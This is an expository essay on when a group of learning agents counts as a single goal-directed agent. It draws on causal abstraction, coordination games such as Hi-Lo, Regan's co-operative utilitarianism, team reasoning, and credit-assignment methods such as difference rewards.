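for every intervention that ω can translate, including no intervention at all. In words, a researcher must get the same result by intervening on the members and then summarising what they do as by translating the intervention and applying it to the one-agent model. If either model has several equilibria, the two must allow the same set of results. The abstraction is strong if every possible intervention on the simpler model also corresponds to some intervention on the detailed one.

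The simpler model must also contain an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues count a decision-maker as an agent with a given utility if it chooses rationally by that utility in every situation the model allows. Their main standard of rationality is best response. By this definition, anything with a constant utility is an agent, because every choice is equally good. To exclude such cases, they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two situations, which is close to the counterfactual test.

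The actor-critic system meets these conditions. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model without the critic, in which one agent maximises expected reward, is a strong abstraction of the full system. The action is the same in both models, whatever the probabilities of the states and rewards.

The proof assumes that the critic predicts correctly for both actions, but best response alone does not guarantee this. The critic's utility depends only on its prediction for the action the actor takes. In the example above, suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.26 for action 0 but mistakenly predicts 0 for action 1. The actor takes action 0. The critic cannot improve its utility because its prediction for that action is correct, and the actor cannot improve its utility either. Both are playing best responses, but the expected reward is 0.26 rather than 0.74, and the one-agent model predicts the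 wrong action. A real critic can make this mistake if the actor stops trying an action too early.

Another result rules out group agency. It has two conditions:

- No member's decision rule changes, whatever else in the model the experimenter changes.
- The translation does not merge any of the situations that the members can observe before they act.

In any strong abstraction that meets these conditions, the group is not a non-trivial agent. If no member's policy ever changes, the group's policy cannot change either. Without the second condition, the group's policy could seem to change when it hasn't. Suppose two robots go Left when a lamp is on and Right when it is off, but the simpler model records only that they saw a lamp. If the experimenter leaves the lamp off more often, the pair goes Right more often, and in the simpler model its policy seems to have changed.

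Two robots that always go Left out of habit meet both conditions, so they are a collective agent only in the trivial sense, however well they score. The result leaves open whether robots that adapt during an episode are a collective agent more than trivially, because a model may treat their choices in later rounds as decisions that respond to earlier ones.

### Countries as single agents

A group can qualify even if its members have different objectives. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

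aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The positive numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore benefit from some pollution at home but lose from pollution worldwide.

The one-agent model treats each country as having a utility of the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. If every country plays a best response to the others, its pollution is

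q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The researchers intervened by lowering the citizens' values of a by different amounts, as taxes or campaigns might do. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate the changes in citizens' preferences into a value of A/B for each country. They then used the one-agent model to predict the results of 500 new interventions. As a baseline, they always predicted the pollution levels that would occur without intervention.

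They compared three ways of voting:

- In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens make it best for everyone to report honestly.
- In median voting, the country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- In random dictator voting, a lottery picks one citizen, whose preferences decide the country's level.

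The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries.

| Voting method | Reduction in error | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The VCG result was predictable, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of exactly the form the model assumes for a country. The one-agent model is therefore an exact abstraction, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect translation. Median voting is a better test, because nothing in its design guarantees that a country will behave as if it had a utility of this form. The small error under median voting suggests treating the country as an agent is a good approximation in that case.

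The result for the random dictator is harder to interpret. Each country follows one person's utility in each vote, but the person changes between votes, so any fixed prediction will often be far off. This is why the baseline error is also large. The result shows that this one-agent model, with its stable utility, does not predict the country. A model whose utility varied at random might do better by the formal condition, which compares probabilities rather than single predictions.

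Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and chose simple assumptions over realistic ones. For example, they assume that the interventions change A/B but not D/B, which they know to be true only for VCG voting. The simulation still shows that agents do not need a shared objective to form a collective agent.

### The two robots under both accounts

The two robots show that a shared objective is not enough either. In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a game with the same structure, in which two agents earn 2 for one matching pair of actions, 1 for the other and 0 for a mismatch. If each agent makes a definite choice and plays a best response, both matching pairs are stable. A single agent that controlled both actions would always choose the pair worth 2. The one-agent model therefore rules out a result that the detailed model allows, so it is not a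 valid abstraction.

The same reasoning applies to the robots. It is stable for the pair to both choose Left, but a single agent maximising the team reward would never choose that outcome.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels the same two robots as one agent because both decision rules respond to the team reward. The label correctly indicates that the robots value the same thing, but it does not show that they choose as a unit, since the procedure tests each decision rule while holding the other fixed.

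Whether the pair is one agent also depends on how each robot reasons. Jørgensen and colleagues define first-mover rationality, in which an agent chooses as if the others would see its choice and play a best response to it. Robot A reasons that if it goes Left, B will go Left and the team will earn 6, and if it goes Right, B will go Right and the team will earn 10. Robot B reasons the same way, so both go Right. The pair then acts as a single maximiser would, and in the similar game in the appendix, the one-agent model is a strong abstraction. Team reasoning, in which each robot works out the best joint action and does its part, would have the same effect here.

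First-mover rationality can still fail when two joint actions tie for best. In the two-driver game, both keeping left and both keeping right are each worth 1. Each driver can expect the other to follow, so both sides look equally good, and the drivers may pick different sides. A single agent steering both cars would not have this problem.

| How the robots choose | Kenton and colleagues' labels | Is the pair one agent that maximises the team reward? |
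|---|---|---|
| Fixed habits | No agents, unless training counts as part of the system | No |
| Best response | One agent | No, because both-Left is also stable |
| First-mover rationality | One agent | Yes, if one joint action is clearly best |

Trained agents seldom play exact best responses. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a researcher can use a weaker standard, such as coming within a fixed distance of the best result, or doing at least as well as any similar policy. With a weak enough standard, both-Left could count as a rational choice for a single agent, since changing only one robot's move makes the result worse. The one-agent model would then need a rule for which of the two stable results the pair settles on. A weaker standard makes it easier for a group to count as an agent, but it makes the label less informative because it rules out less behaviour.

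Their models also describe agents whose policies have settled into an equilibrium, but not the learning that leads there. Some learning methods never settle and keep cycling through the same policies. For large systems, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest treating each complete policy as a single move in a simpler game. For example, an engineer could list "always go Left", "follow the lamp" and "plan for the team reward" as each robot's possible moves, score every combination, and look for the game's equilibria.

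### A joint score for the pair

The maximum-entropy measure, which scores how much better a goal predicts behaviour than a uniform guess does, also distinguishes the pair from its members. This calculation applies MacDermott and colleagues' formula to the robots and is not in their paper. When both robots go Left, each takes the better of its two actions given its partner's action, so each scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

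To score the pair, treat it as one agent that chooses among four joint actions. Both-Left has a utility of 6, both-Right has a utility of 10, and each of the two mismatches has a utility of 0. A model with competence β gives both-Left a probability of

exp(6β) / [exp(6β) + exp(10β) + 2]

This probability is highest when exp(10β) = 3, which makes β about 0.11. It is then 1.93 / 6.93, or 0.279, compared with 0.25 for a uniform guess. The score is

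log₂ 0.279 − log₂ 0.25 = 0.16 bits

out of a maximum of 2.

| What the pair does | Robot A's score | Robot B's score | The pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go Left | 1 of 1 bit | 1 of 1 bit | 0.16 of 2 bits |
| Both go Right | 1 of 1 bit | 1 of 1 bit | 2 of 2 bits |

The pair's score for both-Left is low because no level of competence explains that outcome well. A more competent single agent would choose both-Right more often, and a less competent one would more often produce a mismatch. The exact score assumes the models can coordinate the two moves, as a single controller could. If the models must choose each robot's move independently, the best score is about 0.34 bits, which comes from a model that earns slightly less reward than random choice. Either way, the team reward predicts each robot's move perfectly once its partner's move is known, but explains little of why the pair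 goes Left.

### How a group's training affects its agency

A group's training history affects how likely it is to behave as one agent. Members that learned mainly by cooperating are more likely to form a goal-directed group, even if no member is very goal-directed alone. Competition during training makes this less likely, because members learn to gain influence over one another. Members that never trained together can cooperate only if their skills carry over to new partners.

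A researcher can learn a lot about a group of identical copies by studying one of them, since the members probably share goals and can anticipate one another. A group of specialists, however, may be much more goal-directed than any of its members. One member might forecast outcomes, another rank them, a third search for plans and a fourth act. Each fails at least one of Arbital's conditions for choosing by consequences, but together they could meet all four. Actor-critic systems are a small example, since the critic predicts and the actor chooses. A developer who wanted to limit such a group could leave out the members that plan or act.

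In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) considers these questions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with general abilities comparable to a human's. He compares a single AGI made of several modules with a collective of separate AGIs that can do the same amount of intellectual work. Developers train the modules of a single AGI together on one objective. In a collective, they train each member's policy separately, and members cooperate because it suits their individual incentives.

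Ngo thinks the collective is likely to be less goal-directed, because its members may have conflicting goals. He adds that the opposite could happen if competition between members pushed the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes humanity more dangerous to chimpanzees.

A team of agents trained on one shared reward has separate policies, like a collective, and one training objective, like a single AGI. The shared reward removes one source of conflict, but the agents' own goals may still differ from it, as when one robot pursues a lamp. Even with identical goals, the members of a group can fail to act as one agent, as the robots do at both-Left.

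Ngo describes a related difficulty in retraining a collective to work on a single task. When one agent starts to learn a new skill, it may disrupt the others, which lowers the team's reward and teaches the agent to stop trying. The same thing happens to a robot that tries going Right while its partner still goes Left, because the reward falls from 6 to 0. A single controller could change both moves at once. Ngo adds that a collective is more flexible in that it can redesign how its members work together, whereas the modules of a single AGI fit together more rigidly.

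The line between one agent and several may not be sharp. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Donald Hobson suggests cutting every cable between two sets of computers and seeing whether each side still shows optimising behaviour. By this test, the actor and critic would be parts of one system, since an actor without its critic has no predictions to guide its choices. The two robots would count as two agents because they have no connection to cut while they are choosing, and each can still play a best response.

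### What richer accounts of group agency require

Philosophers have usually required more of a group agent than predictable behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues note that many philosophical accounts require shared intentions or joint commitments, and that some require members to have a mental model of their collaborators. Two robots that always go Left out of habit have none of these. A robot that predicts its partner's move has a simple model of its collaborator, but that model does not give it a joint commitment. It might switch to Right as soon as it expected its partner to, without treating the old arrangement as binding.

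Christian List and Philip Pettit place the requirements on the group rather than on its members. As Jørgensen and colleagues summarise their book *Group Agency* (2011), a group can be an agent in its own right if it has:

- representational states, which describe how things are;
- motivational states, which move it towards some results rather than others;
- a capacity to process these states.

The members do not need to share beliefs or desires. These requirements resemble Arbital's conditions for an individual, but they are stricter than the abstraction-based test, which depends only on behaviour. Two robots that happened to use first-mover rationality could pass that test even if the pair had no representation of its own. Each robot would hold a separate model of the game, and no process would combine these models.

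The pair may come closer to meeting List and Pettit's requirements during training than after it. If training uses a centralised critic, the critic is part of a process that represents the pair's situation and guides both robots. Once the robots are deployed without the critic, whatever they represent is split between them.

Combining members' views does not automatically give a group a coherent view. Suppose three robots vote on whether a passage is open, whether their batteries are full, and whether both are true.

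| | The passage is open | The batteries are full | Both are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot B | Yes | No | No |
| Robot C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each robot's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Suppose the group should enter the passage only when both statements are true. Its first two answers then imply that it should enter, and its third implies that it should stay out. The robots could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the first two statements and deriving the third, but they would then enter the passage even though two of the three believe they should not.

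## When each agent chooses best and the team does not

A team can miss its best outcome even when all its members want the same thing and predict each other correctly. Suppose both robots are planners that want the team reward, and each correctly predicts that the other will go Left. Each therefore goes Left, because going Right alone would earn 0. Each robot meets all four of Arbital's conditions for choosing by consequences, and neither has made a mistake, but the team earns 6 when it could have earned 10.

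### What one agent's action brings about

In a team, the consequences of one agent's action depend on what the others do. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* argues that no choice has consequences in isolation, so the aim of doing the most good gives no useful guidance to an agent that knows nothing about how others are likely to act. The others often reason too, and Hayward (2023) points out in *Doing Our Best* that what they think they should do affects what they will do, and therefore which outcomes the agent can bring about.

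The usual approach is to hold the others' behaviour fixed and compare the results of the agent's own possible actions. Philosophers call these results marginal consequences. Peter Singer has suggested instead giving everyone who takes part in a joint achievement an equal share of the credit. Donald Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, uses two cases to argue against sharing credit. In both, a project needs at least 60 of 100 people, and anyone who stays out produces a separate benefit of 1.

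- The project is worth 110, and 99 people have joined. The last person would get 110/100 = 1.1 in credit for joining, which is more than 1, and so should join even though the project will succeed anyway.
- The project is worth 50, and 59 people have joined. One more person would get 50/60 = 0.83 for joining, and so should stay out even though joining would secure the whole 50.

Sharing credit would not help the robots either. Each would get 3 when both go Left, 5 when both go Right and 0 otherwise, so a robot that switched alone would still drop to 0.

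Holding the partner's behaviour fixed makes sense only if the agent cannot influence it. This is true in the original game, but not in the version where B sees A's move and copies it.

### Person-by-person and team optimality

Economists studied the same gap in the theory of teams. An early text in this field is Marschak and Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). The members of such a team share one goal but may act on different information. The economist Theodore Groves notes that the team has no incentive problem, because its members have no conflict of interest. They can still fail to coordinate.

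Let J(π) be the expected team reward under a joint policy π. The joint policy is team-optimal if

J(π) ≥ J(π′) for every joint policy π′.

It is person-by-person optimal if, for every member i,

J(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every policy πᵢ′ that i could use instead,

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the other members. When all members have the same reward, person-by-person optimality is the same as equilibrium. A team-optimal joint policy is always person-by-person optimal, because a change by one member is one of the changes the whole team could make. Both robots going Left is person-by-person optimal but not team-optimal. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, compares such a case to a contour map on which better outcomes are higher ground. The pair is standing on a lower peak, and any step that one robot takes alone leads downhill.

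Radner proved in 1962 that the two kinds of optimality coincide for a class of teams that meet these conditions:

- The team is static, meaning that no member's action affects what another member observes.
- The reward is strictly concave in the members' actions. Halfway between any two joint actions, the reward is higher than the average of their rewards.
- The reward is continuously differentiable, so it has no kinks or jumps.

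Suppose the robots choose speeds x and y instead of directions, and the team earns

10 − (x − y)² − (x − 2)².

This reward meets the conditions. If both robots start at a speed of 0, the team earns 6. Robot A's best response is a speed of 1, which raises the reward to 8. B then matches it, which raises the reward to 9. A moves to 1.5, for a reward of 9.5, and B follows, for a reward of 9.75. The robots approach a speed of 2 and a reward of 10 without either of them considering a joint change.

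A kink in the reward function can prevent this. Suppose the robots lift opposite ends of a tray to heights x and y, up to a maximum of 10, and earn the lower of the two heights minus half the difference between them. With both ends at 6, they earn 6. If one robot raises its end alone, the tray tilts and the reward falls, so the robots can get stuck at any height.

The two-robot game fails the concavity condition. If A goes Right with probability a and B with probability b, the expected reward is

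J(a, b) = 10ab + 6(1 − a)(1 − b) = 16ab − 6a − 6b + 6.

This function is smooth, but its value halfway between both-Left and both-Right is 4, well below the average of 6 and 10. Many tasks for trained teams have a similar problem because their actions are discrete. The agents also usually see some effects of their partners' actions, so the team is not static.

### Where independent learners end up

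Robots that learn separately each look for an improvement given what the other currently does. If they settle, we can therefore expect them to reach person-by-person optimality, but not necessarily team optimality. In the two-robot game, where they settle depends on where they start.

The slope of J for robot A is 16b − 6, which is positive when b is above 0.375. Robot B's slope is 16a − 6. If both robots start above 0.375, each robot's move towards Right makes Right more attractive to the other, and they end up earning 10. If both start below 0.375, the same process leads them both to choose Left.

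If the robots start on opposite sides of 0.375, each pulls the other towards its own side. If both follow these slopes in small steps of equal scale, the result depends on whether a + b starts above 0.75, because the gap between their probabilities shrinks as they learn while the sum moves further from 0.75.

| A's starting probability of Right | B's starting probability of Right | Starting reward | Where the pair ends up |
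|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.00 | Both Right |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.12 | Both Right |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.40 | Both Left |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.84 | Both Left |

The starting reward predicts the result poorly. If every pair of starting probabilities is equally likely, about 28% of pairs end up at both-Left. Other learning rules can change the outcome when the robots start on opposite sides of the threshold. But when both start on the same side, any rule that steadily raises the probability of the currently better action leads to the same result.

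Chance also matters, because robots learn from single trials rather than exact slopes. Suppose two Q-learning robots start with estimates of 0 for both actions, break ties at random and otherwise always take the action with the higher estimate. Mismatches earn nothing, so the robots keep choosing at random until they match, then repeat that action for ever. Half of such pairs end up at both-Left.

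Exploration, in which a learner occasionally tries the action that looks worse, doesn't solve the problem at ordinary rates. Suppose each robot usually goes Left but tries Right 10% of the time. Left is then worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to each robot and Right is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, so Left still looks better. The robots would have to try Right more than 37.5% of the time for Right to look better. Exploration can more easily change the pair's behaviour when a robot that switches alone doesn't lower the reward. If the reward for both going Left were 0, for example, exploring 10% of the time would be enough, because Right would be worth 1 and Left 0.

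If agent A plans far enough ahead, it might accept a loss to teach its partner B, a Q-learning robot that explores 10% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.5. If A goes Left, the team earns 5.4 per trial on average. If A keeps going Right, the team averages only 1 per trial until B tries Right, which takes about ten trials. B then learns to prefer Right, and the average rises to 9. Compared with going Left, the team loses about 44 in total before B learns, and recovers it in about 12 further trials. With a frozen partner that always goes Left, going Right would lose 6 per trial and gain nothing. Whether Left is A's best choice therefore depends on how far ahead A looks and on whether B is still learning.

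### Regan's argument

Regan's book is about act-utilitarianism, the ethical theory that an act is right if its consequences are at least as good as those of any other act the agent could do. He asks what results are guaranteed if agents do what a theory requires, and the same question applies to decision rules. In his main example, two agents called Whiff and Poof each have a button. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does. These payoffs are the same as in the two-robot game, with pushing in place of going Right.

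If neither pushes, both satisfy act-utilitarianism, since each has done the best possible thing given what the other did. They also satisfy it if both push. Regan concludes that doing what the theory requires is compatible with the best joint result but does not guarantee it. He then argues that the problem affects every theory of the same general type. Applied to the robots, the argument runs as follows:

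1. Suppose a rule specifies only which actions each agent may take, given what the other does. It always permits at least one action.
2. Suppose also that an agent following the rule always gets the best result it can, given what the other does.
3. If B goes Left, A's only best action is Left. By steps 1 and 2, the rule permits A to go Left and nothing else.
4. For the same reason, if A goes Left, the rule permits B only to go Left.
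5. So if both robots go Left, both are following the rule.
6. The team then earns 6 instead of 10, so the rule does not guarantee the best joint result even when everyone follows it.

The conclusion does not apply to a rule that fails the second premise. For example, "Always go Right" guarantees 10 when both robots follow it, but a robot that follows it scores 0 if its partner goes Left. Regan wants a theory to be adaptable, which means the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, together produce the best results they can, given how everyone else behaves. His argument shows that no rule of the kind described in the first premise is adaptable.

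Adding a perfect method for finding the permitted action does not help, because both robots could use it correctly and still go Left. Regan imagines an odd extra requirement that would help. Under this rule, an agent whose partner does not push must also not push, and must think of a higher number than the partner does. Two agents cannot both think of the higher number, so they can both follow the rule only by pushing. Regan calls such theories gimmicky, but the example shows that an adaptable theory has to require something besides the choice of action.

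He also considers several attempts to show that act-utilitarianism requires both agents to push after all:

- One appeals to symmetry. The agents are in the same position, so the theory must require the same of both, and pushing is better than not pushing. But in a game worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does, identical agents get the best result only by acting differently.
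- Another tells each agent to treat the other's two actions as equally likely. Pushing is then worth 5 and not pushing 3. Regan replies that an agent's ignorance does not affect which act would in fact have the best results, and that the method fails with other payoffs.
- Perhaps the agents could agree to push. But if one breaks the agreement, the other does better by breaking it too, so both still satisfy the theory if both break it.

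Another attempt resembles first-mover rationality, in which robot A expects B to respond to whatever A does. Regan objects that this requires that B would have chosen differently if A had, which is a stronger assumption than that B does the best thing given A's actual choice. If this were true of both agents, each one's choice would determine the other's, which he finds paradoxical when neither can influence the other.

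### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan's own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, requires each agent to cooperate with whoever else is cooperating. In outline, each agent should:

1. be ready to do its part in the best plan for the group of cooperators, whoever they turn out to be;
2. identify the others who are willing, understand the situation and correctly identify the other cooperators;
3. find out how everyone else is behaving, or would respond to the group;
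4. work out the best plan for the cooperators, given that behaviour;
5. do its part in the plan.

If both robots do this correctly, each identifies the other as a cooperator and both go Right. If B always goes Left out of habit, A excludes it from the group and also goes Left. The theory avoids Regan's own impossibility argument because it requires correct beliefs about other agents as well as a suitable action. Two robots do not satisfy it if they both go Left because each wrongly believes that the other always goes Left out of habit.

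The difficult part is identifying the cooperators. A must check that B has correctly identified A as a cooperator, which depends on whether A has correctly identified B, and so on. B may also be willing to cooperate but miscalculate, and think the best plan is for A to go Right and B to go Left. If A checks only that B is willing, A goes Right and the team earns 0. Regan adds a step in which each agent drops anyone who has made a mistake and then works out the plan again. After further repairs, he arrives at a procedure that he argues is finite, non-circular and adaptable.

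Regan also acknowledges that the procedure itself has consequences, which the definition of adaptability ignores. It takes time and effort, and in an extreme example a mad telepath will blow up a department store if Whiff uses it. He concedes that this makes the theory imperfect, but says any theory that requires more than an action has the same problem, and theories that require only actions are not adaptable. He also thinks these drawbacks are usually small compared with the benefits of coordination.

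The other objection is that the required beliefs may be impossible to hold. If Poof is willing to cooperate exactly when Whiff believes he is unwilling, Whiff cannot have a correct belief about Poof's willingness. Regan regards such cases as rare. He suggests excluding partners like Poof or requiring agents to satisfy the theory only where they can, but neither suggestion fully satisfies him.

### Team reasoning

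Economists and philosophers developed a simpler alternative for games like this one, which they call Hi-Lo games. Natalie Gold explains that it seems clear both players should choose the option that pays more, but standard game theory cannot recommend it because each player's best choice depends on what the other does. *Theories of Team Agency* (2007), by Gold and Robert Sugden, discusses such games, in which many people choose a strategy that seems rational but that standard theory cannot explain or predict.

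In response, Sugden and Michael Bacharach separately developed the theory of team reasoning. Bacharach (2006) allows in *The Hi-Lo Paradox* that people sometimes reason as members of a team. Each member works out which combination of actions best achieves the common goal, then does their own part. In the two-robot game, robot A asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds that both should go Right, and goes Right.

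Making the robots care more about the team would not have the same effect, because they already rank outcomes only by the team reward. *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* reports a consensus among theorists that no credible change to the players' payoffs can reproduce what team reasoning recommends. An agent that adopts team reasoning keeps the same values but considers what the team should choose instead of what it should choose individually.

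Whether a team reasoner chooses by consequences depends on how it treats an unreliable partner. Suppose robot A knows that B will go Right with a probability of only 0.2. The expected team reward is then 2 if A goes Right and 4.8 if it goes Left, but a strict team reasoner goes Right anyway. It can predict outcomes and it ranks them by team reward, but it searches for the best joint action rather than for whichever of its own actions it predicts will do best, and then outputs its part of that joint action. It therefore fails Arbital's search and action conditions as an individual. The pair might still meet them if both robots reason this way and the pair counts as one agent.

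A more careful team reasoner takes unreliable members into account when it chooses a plan. Suppose each robot follows the plan with probability w, independently of the other, and otherwise goes Left. A plan for both to go Right has an expected reward of

10w² + 6(1 − w)²,

while a plan for both to go Left always earns 6. Going Right is the better plan only when w is above 0.75. If w is 0.9 it earns 8.16, and if w is 0.5 it earns only 4.

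This robot can meet all four conditions. It predicts the result of each plan, ranks the results, searches among plans and acts on the best one. Its options are policies for the team rather than its own single actions, but Arbital's conditions allow an agent to compare policies. It can also do better than a robot that only plays best responses. Suppose w is 0.5 and A expects B to go Right whenever B follows the plan. If A is following the plan, Right is worth 5 and Left 3, so going Right is a best response. Robots that play best responses can therefore keep following a plan that earns 4 on average, while careful team reasoners choose the plan that earns 6.

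The two kinds of reasoning can still lead to different choices when an agent gets new information. If the plan is to go Right and A learns that B is about to go Left, an agent choosing by consequences would go Left. A team reasoner that keeps to the plan anyway is following a rule about its role. Hayward argues that utilitarians should treat both individual reasons and team reasons as fundamental, because many altruists who follow only individual reasons can do worse than if they followed team reasons. He therefore needs a way to align the two.

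### Whether accurate beliefs are enough

Parfit thinks consequentialists can solve Regan's problem without a new theory. He distinguishes the act that would in fact have the best results from the act an agent should choose on the available evidence. Suppose floodwater threatens ten miners, who are equally likely to be all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine either way. Rescuers should close the third gate, even though one of the other two would certainly save all ten.

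Regan's objection concerns the act that actually has the best results, but agents have to decide by expected results. Parfit argues that each agent in the two-robot game should predict that the other will aim for the best outcome, and should therefore do the same. Even an agent that thinks the other is equally likely to choose either option should aim for 10, because doing so has an expected value of 5 and the alternative has an expected value of 3.

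The prediction can come from salience, the tendency of one option to stand out. Suppose two rescuers must independently choose the same one of three plans. One plan saves nine people, and the others save ten each. The first stands out because the other two save the same number, so each rescuer can expect the other to choose it. Egoists can use salience too, so Parfit sees no need for a special cooperative morality. He accepts that the method can fail, as when a credible joker tells each agent that the other will choose the worse option and both then choose it, but he blames the joker and not the theory.

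Accurate beliefs alone are not enough, however. In the pair of planners that always go Left, each robot's belief about the other is correct. Parfit's solution requires each agent to believe that its partner will aim for 10, and that belief does not follow from consequentialism. If B is a consequentialist, its choice depends on what it expects A to do, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Regan similarly argues that even if it is obvious that both agents should push, this is not because act-utilitarianism requires it.

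Agents who assume equal odds about each other's choices can still miss the best outcome. Regan gives another version of the game in which A going Right alone earns 5 instead of 0. With equal odds, Right is worth 7.5 to A and Left is worth 3, so A goes Right. For B, Right is worth 5 and Left is worth 5.5, so B goes Left and the team earns 5. If B instead predicts A's choice, it goes Right and the team earns 10. Parfit can fairly say that better prediction solves this case, but B can predict A's choice only because A assumes equal odds.

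Parfit is right that a consequentialist with good reason to expect the other agent to go Right needs no new decision rule to act on that belief. Team reasoning is useful when nothing else supplies the belief, as when two agents meet for the first time and no option stands out that both can be expected to notice. Separately trained robots may not share a sense of what stands out, even if people do. If two robots have always gone Left together, their history has the same effect as the joker, because it gives each good evidence that the other will go Left again.

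Parfit also suggests that consequentialists can judge a set of acts as a whole. They can then say that each agent acted rightly but the two together acted wrongly, because together they could have done better. He considers this simpler than Regan's theory, which he calls extremely complicated and, by Regan's own admission, a partial failure. The judgement gives neither robot a reason to switch alone, but it is more useful to an engineer, who can change both policies at once.

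## What shared and per-agent rewards teach an agent about its own effects

An engineer can also change the rewards that agents train on. This affects which outcomes the trained agents are likely to favour, but it does not settle whether they choose by consequences. The prisoner's dilemma shows that the two are separate. In this game, two players each cooperate or defect:

| A's action | B's action | A's reward | B's reward | Sum |
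|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Let A be a planner that always plays a best response. If it ranks outcomes by its own reward, it defects whatever B does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If it ranks them by the sum, it cooperates whatever B does, because 6 is more than 5 and 5 is more than 2. It is equally consequentialist under both rewards, because in each case it predicts the outcomes of its two actions and takes the action whose outcome it ranks higher. A policy that cooperates or defects out of habit is not consequentialist under either reward.

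### Learning from a reward that everyone affects

Du and colleagues point out that a single reward for the whole team does not indicate whose action earned it. Working out how much each agent contributed is called credit assignment.

The problem gets worse as the team grows. Suppose 100 agents each add independent, normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 to the team reward, so the total noise has a variance of 100. One agent has two actions, and the better one raises the team reward by 1. The agent tries each action ten times and compares the averages. If the reward contained only its own noise, the agent would rank the actions wrongly about 1% of the time. With the whole team's noise, it ranks them wrongly about 41% of the time. It would need 1,000 trials of each action to reduce the error rate to about 1%.

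*Critical-State RL* (2026) derives a similar result for one language model that makes K decisions and receives a single reward for all of them. The signal-to-noise ratio falls as 1/√K, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to K. The extra noise averages to zero, so it does not bias learning, but a training run may end long before the noise averages out.

An agent can therefore receive a high reward for results it did not affect. If its teammates happen to do well when it turns Left, training makes it more likely to turn Left again. Once it rarely tries other actions, it gets little evidence that turning Left made no difference.

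We can normally explain what a pseudoconsequentialist system does by what similar actions achieved in the past, but poor credit assignment can make even this explanation false. The agent turns Left because high rewards followed earlier Left turns, but other agents produced those rewards.

The noise can also affect an agent after training. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) note in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* that an agent in a large team will struggle to decide how to act if most of what matters to it depends on others. A planner that wants a high team reward has this problem too, because it must predict what many other agents will do.

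### Lazy agents

Under a shared reward, an agent can receive the full reward while contributing almost nothing, which researchers call the lazy-agent problem. It can arise when one agent learns faster than another. Suppose robot A can earn 8 for the team by itself. A skilled partner would add 4, but a beginner would get in the way and reduce the total by 2. While robot B is still a beginner, training rewards it for standing still, so the team stays at 8 when it could have reached 12.

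B's idleness does not show that B is indifferent to the team. A planner that wanted the team reward would also stand still if it expected to get in the way and did not look far enough ahead to see the benefit of practice.

Similar behaviour occurs in teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists it among five recurring failures. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which one model acts as both a planner, which sets intermediate goals, and a reasoner, which carries them out. Both roles train on a reward for the final answer. To measure a step's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to it and checked how much the probabilities for the next step changed.

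Both roles had substantial influence before training. Afterwards, the reasoner had much less and often left steps blank or copied the planner. The system's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

Zhang and colleagues trace much of this laziness to the training method rather than to the shared reward alone. The method averages each update over the number of turns in a conversation. For the same reward, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn conversation but only 1/4 in a four-turn one. This favours short conversations, in which the reasoner tends to do little. Removing the averaging reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

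### Difference rewards

Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but they can lead agents into social dilemmas, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. A difference reward is designed to reduce the noise without setting the agent against the team. It is the team reward minus what the team would have earned if a default, such as doing nothing, had replaced the agent's action:

D(a) = G(a, others) − G(default, others)

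Here G is the team reward, a is the agent's action and "others" stands for everyone else's actions. To see that the agent ranks its own actions as the team reward does, take any two actions x and y and hold the others fixed:

D(x) − D(y) = [G(x, others) − G(default, others)] − [G(y, others) − G(default, others)]

= G(x, others) − G(y, others).

The default term cancels because it does not depend on what the agent did. The equality holds for every combination of the others' actions, so it also holds on average when the agent is uncertain about them. Wolpert and Tumer call rewards factored if, with the others' actions fixed, any change that raises an agent's own reward also raises the team's. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that rewards are factored when they subtract from the team's reward any term that does not depend on the agent's own move.

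If the team reward is a sum of 100 separate contributions, the subtraction removes the other 99 and cuts the variance of the noise from 100 to 1. If the contributions interact, some of the other agents' noise remains.

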